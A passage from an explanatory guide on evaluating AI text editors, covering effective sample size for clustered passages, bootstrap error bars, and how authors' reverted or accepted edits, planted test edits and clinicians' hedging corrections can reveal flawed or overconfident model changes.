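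One cause of such errors is treating related items as independent. Ten passages from the same essay share an author, a subject and often a fault, and an editor that misreads the essay may spoil several of them. A standard approximation is

effective sample size = number of passages ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of passages from each text and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 10 passages from each of 10 texts and a correlation of 0.2, the 100 passages are worth only about 36 independent ones. It is better to take a few passages from many texts.

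The same applies to several edits in one passage. The evaluator can estimate the margin of error by repeatedly drawing texts at random, with all their passages and edits, and recalculating the net score each time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this method. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for handling related items and for choosing a sample size in advance.

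### When authors undo edits

Authors can supply further evidence by restoring any of their original wording they want back. If an author undoes an edit because it changed the meaning, that is strong evidence of harm. If they undo it only because they liked their own wording better, the edit may have been neutral, or even an improvement for readers. The evaluator should therefore ask authors why they undid each edit.

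Leaving an edit in place is weak evidence that it helped. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short research proposal, then gave each of them eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited an invented theory. The analysis compared students who only accepted or rejected each suggestion with others who also had to write down why.

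| Suggestions accepted | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |

The students who gave reasons accepted fewer suggestions overall, about 64% compared with 73%, but made better choices. So a high acceptance rate can be a sign of careless checking. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, one participant described the suggestions as "more like a default".

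If the evaluator plants some edits that are known to be good or bad, the authors' mistakes can be taken into account:

share of flawed edits = (share rejected − *s*) ÷ (*b* − *s*)

Here *s* is the share of sound edits that authors reject and *b* is the share of flawed ones they reject. Without written reasons, the students rejected 19% of the sound suggestions and 35% of the flawed ones. If authors with the same rejection rates rejected 23% of an editor's changes, the formula would give an estimate that a quarter of the changes were flawed. Because 19% and 35% are close, small errors in these rates would change the estimate a lot. When students had to give reasons, the rates were 14% and 59%, which would make the estimate much more reliable. The planted edits also have to resemble the editor's real ones, because a fluent change of emphasis may be harder to notice than an invented theory.

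Corrections by many authors can also reveal a consistent fault. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts of medical notes with the final versions clinicians approved. Among the passages they replaced, 4,803 gained a hedge such as "possibly" where there had been none, and 3,135 lost all their hedges. This suggests that the drafts were often too certain, although some clinicians may be cautious writers. If authors' corrections to a model's edits showed the same pattern, an evaluator would have good reason to add more changes of certainty to the meaning check.
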